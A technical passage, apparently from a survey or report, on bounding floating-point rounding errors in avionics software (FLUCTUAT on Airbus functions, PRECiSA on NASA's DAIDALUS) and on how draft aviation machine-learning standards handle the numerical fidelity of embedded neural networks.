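Delmas and colleagues suggest that engineers study how the compiler behaves and adapt the analysis to it, use a compiler that has been proved correct, or analyse the executable directly. Airbus avoided the problem by using a compiler that made no such changes, which let its engineers trace the executable back to the source code, as revision B already required.

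The verifier may also need approval, known as tool qualification, and the effort depends on what the tool replaces. Pothon explains that a verification tool needs only the lowest qualification level if its results count only towards the objective that it checks directly. If a developer of level A or B software also uses the results to omit other checks, the tool has to meet a stricter level, which requires a full description of its functions and more detail about its architecture. The same distinction would probably apply to a neural-network verifier, depending on whether its certificates added to the robustness tests or replaced some of them.

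### How FLUCTUAT separates exact values from rounding

Airbus's flight-control computers used fixed-point arithmetic until the 1990s, and later generations used floating point. Engineers build much of this software from diagrams of standard blocks, such as filters and trigonometric functions. They checked each block's accuracy with tests and manual analysis, which Delmas and colleagues describe as costly and error-prone. In 2009 they reported how FLUCTUAT, a tool from the French research centre CEA, could automate part of this work.

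FLUCTUAT reads C code and uses abstract interpretation to follow two versions of every variable, one in exact arithmetic and one in floating point. It represents the exact value as a central value plus a sum of uncertain terms:

x = x_0 + x_1 ε_1 + … + x_n ε_n,

where each ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1. An input between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε_1. If the program subtracts this input from itself, the two ε_1 terms cancel and the tool gets exactly 0. Ordinary interval arithmetic would forget that both numbers are the same and return the range from −1 to 1.

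The tool FLUCTUAT represents a floating-point value as the exact value plus an error, and writes both as sums of terms. Each operation that may round adds a new term to the error, which FLUCTUAT labels with the line of code responsible. The tool carries these terms through later operations, so an engineer can see a bound on the total error and the lines that contribute most to it.

### Error bounds for an arctangent, a sine and a filter

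For inputs between 0 and 1, the arctangent in the Airbus study uses the formula

arctan(x) ≈ x − x³ / (3 + 1.8x²).

Simple identities extend the arctangent formula to all other inputs. FLUCTUAT took a hundredth of a second to prove that float64 rounding changes the result by at most 4.83 × 10^-16 for any finite input. This bound limits the difference between the program's result and the formula's exact value, not the program's distance from the true arctangent. At x = 1 the formula gives 0.7917 instead of 0.7854, an error more than ten trillion times the rounding bound.

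The sine function was harder to analyse. The program computes it by interpolating between table entries spaced half a degree apart. FLUCTUAT bounded the result between −1.5 and 1.5 in exact arithmetic, but its floating-point bounds were about ±3 trillion. It also produced a warning that the exact and floating-point versions could take different branches.

The warning revealed a real bug. For angles above 180 degrees, the program subtracts a whole number of turns, which it finds by adding 180, dividing by 360 and dropping the fraction. For an angle just below 900 degrees, the sum is just below 1,080, but a rounding error in the last digit can make it exactly 1,080, and the quotient is then exactly 3. The program then subtracts three turns instead of two and gets an angle slightly below −180 degrees. For that angle, it reads past the end of the table and uses an arbitrary number from memory.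 Adding one entry to the table fixed the bug.

Even then, the first full analysis took four hours and gave an error bound of 0.0175, much too large for a table accurate to 0.0001. A run on sample inputs produced errors of only about 10^-16, which suggested that the analysis was too coarse. The researchers then split the input range at the table's entries, so that the tool never treated two table segments as one. This cut the time to 97 seconds and the bound to 4.97 × 10^-16.

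More than 99 per cent of the remaining bound came from the line that doubles the angle. Doubling a binary number only changes its exponent and causes no rounding unless the result overflows, so most of this bound, though tiny, is probably an overestimate.

Filters combine new inputs with their own earlier outputs, so a rounding error in one output carries into later ones. For a simple filter, FLUCTUAT still found a bound on this error that holds for any number of steps.

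| Function | Inputs | Proved bound on rounding error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | Every finite float64 number | 4.83 × 10^-16 | 0.01 seconds |
| Sine, after the fix | −180 to 180.5 degrees | 4.97 × 10^-16 | 97 seconds |
| Filter | Any sequence of numbers from 0 to 1 | 3.14 × 10^-14 | 7 minutes |
| Filter with uncertain coefficients | Any sequence of numbers from 0 to 1 | 7.9 × 10^-14 | 21 minutes |

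Delmas and colleagues judge such errors by whether they are negligible compared with the imprecision of the computer's inputs and outputs. The filter would pass this test easily, because even a sensor accurate to one part in a billion would introduce an error about 30,000 times the filter's rounding bound. For the sine, they instead compare the rounding error with the accuracy of the table. Both comparisons make the accuracy objective concrete, but the researchers chose them and the standard does not require them.

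The results come from the tool's developers and Airbus engineers, and for confidentiality the code only resembles Airbus's actual flight code. In 2009, everyday use by Airbus's development teams was planned but had not begun. CEA had also applied FLUCTUAT to a 33,000-line program for a European cargo spacecraft, so the method could handle more than short functions.

Nürnberger (2019) took a similar approach for a research aircraft in the thesis *Development of Elementary Mathematics Functions in an Avionics Context*. Many mathematical libraries have no proof of their precision, and Nürnberger argues that an embedded system does not need accuracy to the last bit. Nürnberger restricts each function to the inputs the flight-control system needs, formally proves its precision, and chooses among possible formulas by worst-case execution time. The accuracy objective covers both precision and timing,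 and the developer could give up unneeded digits to make the program faster.

### NASA's detect-and-avoid library

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to look out for other traffic, so its software has to detect nearby aircraft and keep away from them. NASA's DAIDALUS library checks whether two aircraft are "well clear" of each other, meaning far enough apart in distance and time. RTCA's requirements for these systems include NASA's programs as reference implementations.

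NASA proved properties of DAIDALUS in PVS, a proof assistant similar to Rocq, but the proofs assume exact real numbers. At first, NASA used only tests to compare the programs with this real-number specification. In *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues instead generated a new C program from the specification and proved how closely the two agree.

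Their main tool, PRECiSA, replaces each exact operation with a floating-point one and calculates a bound on the rounding error. It writes the bound into the C code as a contract, a statement the code must satisfy, and produces a proof of the bound for PVS to check. Another tool, Frama-C, generates the conditions that must hold for the code to meet its contracts, and the researchers proved these conditions in PVS. The checks also rule out overflow. An engineer does not have to trust PRECiSA's error calculation, because PVS would reject a faulty proof.

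The most distinctive part is how the program handles branches. One function estimates the time until two aircraft are closest. It first calculates

g = s_x v_x + s_y v_y,

where s is their relative position and v their relative velocity. If g is negative, the aircraft are approaching and the function returns a time. Otherwise it returns −1. When g is very close to zero, rounding can change its sign, and the answer jumps from a long time to −1.

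PRECiSA therefore gives the function a third possible result, a warning that the exact calculation might have taken the other branch. With an error bound E, the program returns a time if g is below −E, −1 if g is at least E, and the warning otherwise. Some warnings are unnecessary because E can overestimate the error, but the program always warns when rounding changes which branch is taken.

The dot-product bound explains the size of E. Suppose all four inputs are between 1 and 2, so the magnitudes of the two products add up to at most 8. Each product carries up to four relative errors of size u, two from storing its inputs, one from the multiplication and one from the addition. In float64, this gives

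E ≈ 4u × 8 ≈ 3.55 × 10^-15,

which is also PRECiSA's figure. For these inputs g is never below 2, so the warning cannot occur and the example only illustrates the calculation. With distances of up to 100 kilometres and speeds of up to 300 metres per second in each direction, the same formula gives about 3 × 10^-8 in float64 and 14 in float32.

PRECiSA handles functions that return yes or no differently. For each one, it generates one C function that confirms a definite yes and another that confirms a definite no. If neither can confirm its result, the program returns a warning. Ferreira and colleagues do not describe how an aircraft should react to this warning. A designer could treat it as a possible conflict, which is cautious but could cause unnecessary manoeuvres.

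The whole specification had so many branches that PRECiSA ran for three hours without finishing. The researchers then divided it into six cases, according to whether the vertical gap between the aircraft was shrinking, constant or growing and whether their horizontal separation was changing. They proved in PVS that the six cases together match the original, and PRECiSA generated the code for all of them in under 15 minutes. The researchers had to manually rewrite the specification, choose the cases and write the function that selects among them.

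### What carries over to neural networks

FLUCTUAT and PRECiSA prove that, for every input in a range, a program's result stays within a known distance of the exact result. A neural-network certificate needs the same kind of statement. The overall argument, an exact-arithmetic proof plus a bound on the rounding error, can also stay the same for neural networks. Murray's certifier already uses it for fully connected ReLU networks.

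Tracking individual errors as these tools do is harder for large neural networks. The arctangent needs about ten operations, so FLUCTUAT can give each rounding error its own term. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs performs two million operations, and the tool would have to carry their error terms through every later layer. Analyses of large networks therefore combine the errors of a whole sum or layer into one bound. As a result, they cannot detect cancellations between errors, as FLUCTUAT can, or identify the lines of code that contribute most to the total error.

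Neural networks have few branches that matter. A program can implement ReLU as a branch, but taking the wrong one does little harm. If the exact value is −10^-7 and rounding makes it 10^-7, ReLU returns 10^-7 instead of 0, so the error does not grow. The sine bug was dangerous because a tiny error led to a very different result. An analysis should therefore treat ReLU as a continuous function. If it followed both branches at every neuron, 1,000 neurons could produce up to 2^1000 combinations, and the branches in DAIDALUS were already difficult for PRECiSA to analyze.

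A classifier does have one critical branch, at the end, where it chooses the class with the highest score. PRECiSA's warning would work well there. If that score's lead over another class's score is smaller than the bound on the lead's rounding error, the program could report that exact arithmetic might have given another class. Once the bound is known, this takes only one comparison per competing class. The warning covers only the current input, so it does not replace a robustness certificate.

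Airbus's method of connecting source code to the executable would suit a network that runs as plain C code on one processor, but it would be much harder to apply to a GPU library that chooses its convolution method at run time.

Conventional functions also have a definition independent of the software. An engineer can compare a sine program with the mathematical sine and see that its rounding error is tiny beside the error from its lookup table. A trained network has no such formula for the right answer. Engineers can measure its rounding error only against the trained model, whose own errors they know only from test data. Draft standards for machine learning have to deal with this difference.

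## How standards for learned components treat numerical accuracy

The draft aviation standard for machine learning deals with rounding indirectly. Developers have to show that the program in the aircraft reproduces the trained model closely enough to keep the properties they verified after training. Each project's requirements determine the acceptable difference, much as they do under DO-178C.

### Two kinds of accuracy

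Rules about AI usually use "accuracy" to mean how well a model's predictions match the truth. Rounding error is the difference between the computed output and the output that exact arithmetic would give. Suppose the true value is 0.5, the model gives 0.55 in exact arithmetic, and the program in the aircraft returns 0.5500007. The prediction error is about 0.05, of which better arithmetic would remove only the rounding error of 0.0000007.

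The word "precision" is similarly ambiguous. Numerical analysts use it to mean the number of digits in a format. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the FAA uses it to mean how closely a model's output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data. A float16 program can therefore be much more precise in the FAA's sense than a float64 program.

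A requirement on predictive accuracy limits rounding errors only loosely. Tests of the embedded program itself include the effects of its rounding errors, so they will probably reveal errors that spoil many predictions, but they can easily miss errors that spoil a few, as they did for Murray's sabotaged networks.

### The draft standard for aviation

SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE have been working on the aviation standard in a joint committee since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the publication target. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now gives 31 December 2026 as the target. A volume of supporting information is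 due in mid-2027.

The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It applies to software up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Code for a level C network must also meet DO-178C's accuracy objective.

Under the draft, a network exists in three forms. The trained model runs in the software that trained it, usually on graphics processors. The model description is a written specification of the finished network, without training details such as the learning rate. The embedded program runs on the aircraft's computer. Developers write the description from the trained model and build the program from the description, so the description serves the same role as software requirements in a conventional project.

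Valot and colleagues refine the draft's expectations for the description into two objectives. The description must unambiguously define every operation and the rules for combining operations. It must also have a definite meaning, which the embedded program must preserve. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, call this semantics preservation the main objective of the standard's implementation process. Developers who meet it don't have to repeat all the earlier verification on the embedded program.

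DO-178C alone would not establish that the program faithfully reproduces the trained model. Its checks compare each piece of software with its own requirements, and the trained model is not one of those pieces. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers therefore have to assess the program's fidelity to the model after integrating it into the wider system or software.

### Exact and approximate replication

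Valot and colleagues describe the draft's objectives as open to interpretation. A developer could try to reproduce the trained model's output bit for bit, or accept small differences that preserve its verified properties.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) compares several conditions that a developer might impose. The report comes from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software, and its advice is not binding. The strictest condition requires the two programs to return the same output for every input. A weaker one requires their outputs to differ by less than a small number ε for every input. Still weaker conditions require the outputs to be equal or close only on average, or with high probability.

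Exact equality between the implemented and trained models preserves every property of the trained model, but Cima and colleagues warn that it is hard to achieve, partly because reordering floating-point operations can change the result. It would also require assurance about what the training software computes. In April 2021, TensorFlow alone contained more than 9,500 C++ source files and 3,000 Python files. Valot and colleagues report that an earlier project considered bit-exact replication for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu and found it costly because running the trained model involves so many components.

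A certificate for one program transfers to another if their outputs differ by at most ε on every input and ε is small compared with the certified margin. A small average difference is not enough. Suppose two programs agree on 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely inputs and differ by 1 on the remaining input. Their average difference is only 0.0001, but a score that is wrong by 1 could easily overturn a certified margin of 0.1.

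A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the embedded program, even if that program replicates the trained model bit for bit, because the trained model also rounds. If an engineer copied one of Murray's sabotaged networks bit for bit from the training computer to an aircraft, the copy would pass the strictest replication test, but its certificates would still be false. Exact replication preserves only what the engineer has established about the trained program with its rounding taken into account.

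Cima and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect the embedded platform to compute the network's mathematical function "up to controlled rounding errors", but think this would be much harder to guarantee for the training platform. An engineer could therefore leave the training platform out of the argument, prove the property for the exact function and bound the embedded program's rounding errors. This approach would fit EASA's guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment. With this approach, the engineer would still need to link the performance tests on the trained model to the embedded program separately.

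### How much detail the description contains

Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail for describing a model, each including the previous one. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 shows how the levels differ.

| Level | What the description specifies | Possible results in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Formulas on real numbers | 1 (exact arithmetic) |
| SL1 | Number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range | 0 or 1 |
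| SL2 | The order of all operations, and the approximations used for functions such as tanh | 0, if the order is left to right and every step rounds to float32 |
| SL3 | Hardware instructions, registers and rounding rule | 0 or 1, depending on the registers, but always the same one |

SL3 is necessary for exact replication because some processors calculate in registers that hold more bits than the format. Such a register can hold 2^24 + 1 exactly, so the sum is 1 even when the terms are added from left to right. If the compiler runs out of registers and moves the intermediate result to memory, the processor rounds it to float32 and the sum becomes 0. A C programmer can force this rounding by declaring the variable "volatile", which makes the program write it to memory and read it back.

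A more detailed description of the trained model lets the embedded program stay closer to that model, so the developer needs to reserve less of the error allowance for replication. But it takes more work to produce and is more closely tied to one computer.

A robustness certificate from a typical verifier describes the network at SL0, but the program in the aircraft always runs at SL3, whether or not anyone has written down the details. The deviation is the total effect of what the three higher levels add.

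### From a performance requirement to an error limit

Instead of requiring exact replication, Valot and colleagues calculate how far the embedded program may differ from the trained model before it could violate a requirement. Let y be the true value for an input, t the trained model's output and p the embedded program's output. Then

|p − y| ≤ |t − y| + |p − t|.

Suppose the designer allows an error of at most R, and the trained model's largest error on the test set is E. The embedded program also meets the requirement on that test set if it never differs from the trained model by more than R − E. The same method works for averages, but each measure of performance needs its own formula. For the network that estimates a helicopter's weight, the requirements include these:

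| Measure | Trained model | Requirement | Allowed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | at most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Average absolute error | 0.053 | at most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Average signed error | −0.017 | at most 0.03 in size | 0.012 |
| R² | 0.841 | at least 0.83 | 0.008 |

The program has to stay within the smallest of these numbers. The designer sets each requirement, so the allowance for rounding is whatever the trained model's error leaves unused. If the trained model's largest error were exactly 1.0, the allowance would be zero and the program would have to reproduce the model's outputs exactly. A designer can avoid this by holding the trained model to a stricter requirement from the start, which reserves room for rounding.

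The method divides the work between data scientists, who compare the trained model with the true values, and software engineers, who compare the embedded program with the trained model. The software engineers need only the trained model's outputs and the limit, not the true values or the performance measures.

For classifiers, Valot and colleagues assume that every score can move by up to ε in either direction. They calculate the lowest possible accuracy for several values of ε, and choose the largest ε for which that accuracy still meets the requirement. An image that the trained model classifies correctly will still be classified correctly if the correct class leads by more than 2ε. For example, suppose the model classifies 970 of 1,000 images correctly, and the lead is more than 0.002 in 955 of these. With ε = 0.001, the program's accuracy on the 1,000 images is at least 95.5 per cent.

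This protects overall accuracy but not each individual answer. With a requirement of 95 per cent, the program could misclassify up to 15 images that the trained model gets right and still count as preserving the model's semantics. A single changed answer can be enough to invalidate a robustness certificate.

For networks that locate objects in a picture, the usual measure of accuracy is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 10 × 10 and the network predicts a 9 × 9 box with the same lower left corner. The measure is 81/100 = 0.81. If rounding can move the predicted box's upper right corner by 0.1 along each axis, the box may shrink to 8.9 × 8.9, which lowers the measure to about 0.79 and would make the detection fail if the required minimum is 0.8.

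### Measured errors for a second helicopter network

Besides the weight estimator, Valot and colleagues tested a simpler network that calculates loads on a helicopter. It has three fully connected layers with ReLU activations, and its test set contains 2,000 samples. Under the strictest requirement, an R² of at least 0.8, the allowed difference was 0.015.

The group trained both networks in float32 with Keras, a programming library, and exported them to ONNX, a file format for exchanging networks between programs. Two tools then generated C code for the load network. Neither could handle the weight estimator, so the group rebuilt it by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software. The group compiled the generated code without optimisation for the T1042, a processor for embedded systems. The shorter number formats ran only on an ordinary Intel server.

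| Load network | Largest difference from the trained model | Group's verdict at a limit of 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| float32 on the server | 3 × 10^-7 | Pass |
| float32 on the T1042, either code generator | 7 × 10^-7 | Pass |
| float16 | 2 × 10^-3 | Pass |
| 16-bit integers | 2 × 10^-3 | Pass |
| bfloat16 | 1 × 10^-2 | Fail |
| 14-bit integers | 1 × 10^-2 | Fail |
| 12-bit integers | 3 × 10^-2 | Fail |
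| 10-bit integers | 1 × 10^-1 | Fail |

Two of these verdicts contradict the published limit, since 0.01 is less than 0.015, but that limit is too high. As with the weight estimator, the formula uses the average signed error (0.0003 here) instead of the average absolute error (0.033). Correcting this lowers the limit to about 0.003. Bfloat16 and 14-bit integers then fail, float16 passes narrowly, and float32 on the T1042 still passes by a factor of more than 4,000.

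These measurements cover only the test set. Valot and colleagues note that the relevant objective in EASA's guidance limits verification to that set, and that this may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation. The developers chose the set to represent normal operation, not to find unusually large rounding errors. Comparing two programs' outputs does not require true values, so engineers could easily run many more inputs, including artificial ones.

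A proof may already be possible for the load network, because Murray's error bounds apply to fully connected ReLU networks. If the trained model and the embedded program each deviate from the exact function by at most D, they differ from each other by at most 2D. One worst-case bound could therefore support both an exact-arithmetic certificate and the replication objective, provided it covers the arithmetic methods used on both computers.

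### What ONNX leaves open

The ONNX specification defines a network as a graph of operations. It also defines standard data types and built-in operators. A matrix multiplication appears in the file as a single node. The file does not specify the order in which to add the products, so each library can use the fastest method for its hardware. This flexibility is useful in an exchange format because an order that suits one processor could be slow on another.

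Valot and colleagues place ONNX at SL0 and find that, even at that level, some operators lack important details. ONNX falls short of SL1 because it records each number's format but not what happens when a result is outside the format's range. For example, 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, so one program may return 127 for 127 + 1 while another wraps around to −128. For a score or a steering command, that difference is far more serious than a rounding error.

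Converting a model can introduce other errors. Cima and colleagues describe how one library's convolution becomes a generic convolution in the file and then another library's convolution on the target computer. The two libraries may treat the edges of an image differently or define a parameter slightly differently. Such errors can be much larger than a rounding bound, so an engineer has to rule them out separately. Valot and colleagues had to adjust the exported files by hand or by script before the code generators would accept them.

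The SONNX working group is developing a restricted version of ONNX for safety-related systems. Its goal, according to *SONNX* (Jenn, 2026), is to define a precise and unambiguous syntax and meaning for models that developers translate into executable programs. Critical Software, a company in the group, says the aims include formal definitions of operators and whole graphs, and properties that a computer can check. A related 2026 project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applies formal verification to a small set of operators.

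A formal definition of matrix multiplication on real numbers specifies which products belong in each sum, but not how far a float32 result may be from the exact one. A safety profile could add a fixed order of operations, which would make results easier to reproduce, or a maximum error for each operator, which would let programmers choose the order. The maximum error is more directly useful for a certificate because it could replace the fresh error β_l in the layer-by-layer recursion, and the engineer would not need to know how the library computes each sum.

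### Error limits for single operators

ML Platform's *TOSA Specification* defines a small set of basic operators to which developers can reduce the operators of larger machine-learning libraries. Unlike ONNX as Valot and colleagues describe it, TOSA aims to describe each operator's numerical behaviour, covering precision, range, scaling and saturation (replacing a result that is too large with the largest available number).

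For integer arithmetic, a specification can determine the result completely. Suppose a program adds several integers to get 5, divides by 2, and stores the result as an integer. The result could be 2 or 3, so the specification has to state the rounding rule. Two devices that follow the specification then return identical results, whatever order they add in, as long as no intermediate sum overflows or saturates. A floating-point specification that doesn't fix the order of addition has to allow a range of results.

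*DirectML Operator Tolerance Conformance* describes how to set such a range for DirectML, Microsoft's library for running machine-learning operators on graphics processors. It counts the operations in an operator that can lose digits and allows an error of one unit in the last place (ULP) for each. A ULP is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. Operations that are always exact, such as taking a maximum or doubling, count as zero. Softmax on a list of n scores counts as 3n + 3 operations, so a list of ten scores gets a tolerance of 33 ULPs, or a relative error of about 4 × 10^-6 in float32.

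For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, the same counting rule gives about 6,100 ULPs, or a relative error of up to 7 × 10^-4. When all the products have the same sign, the dot-product bound is about four times smaller, because it allows half a ULP per rounding and counts only the roundings that affect each product. In DirectML's experiments with long sums and products, the error was at most about a third of what the counting rule gives, even when every operation rounded in the same direction.

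The counting rule fails when terms cancel because it assumes that values grow. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 has two additions, so its tolerance would be 2 ULPs. In float32 the program can return 0 instead of 1, an error of 2^23 (more than eight million) ULPs near 1. A limit that is safe for every input has to depend on the products' magnitudes, as the dot-product bound does.

To bound the error of a whole network, an engineer still has to combine the operators' limits across layers, and needs a reason to believe that the library always stays within them.

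### What the aviation authorities ask for

EASA has published its guidance while the committee finishes the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several objectives that affect numerical accuracy. Developers must document every change they make when moving a model from the training computer to the aircraft, and show that none of the changes degrades the model's behaviour. If they later change the hardware or the development tools, they must analyse which earlier evidence still holds. A new compiler that regroups sums would probably require this analysis.

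EASA does not initially accept applications that use machine learning in level A or B components. It is still preparing its formal rules. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA opened consultation on a first proposal about AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that a later proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

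EASA (2026) has also drafted a third issue of its guidance, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. Engineers often use reinforcement learning to train controllers, where rounding errors can accumulate from step to step.

EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace studied formal methods, which use mathematical proof, in a joint project called ForMuLA, and the project's report was published in April 2023. They used these methods to check the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings. Collins Aerospace (2023) presents formal methods as an anticipated way to comply with some of EASA's key objectives.

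In its summary of the project, EASA says that the tools need to become more scalable and more widely applicable. The summary does not mention floating-point arithmetic or recommend particular tools. A developer whose verifier leaves out rounding still has to account for that limit under DO-333.

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Its first examples include a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm and has the low criticality level D. Collins and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say the evidence included the network's design, training data and test results.

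The FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the finished system. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly), and to show that the deployed system meets them. A Lipschitz constant derived for exact arithmetic bounds the sensitivity of the exact function, but rounding can make the deployed program's output jump between neighbouring inputs. A certificate that includes rounding would therefore be more direct evidence that the deployed system meets its sensitivity requirement.

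### Cars and general AI standards

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks in any field. If a carmaker assesses robustness with a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic, it needs a bound on how far the network's floating-point outputs can deviate from the exact ones, just as an aircraft maker does.
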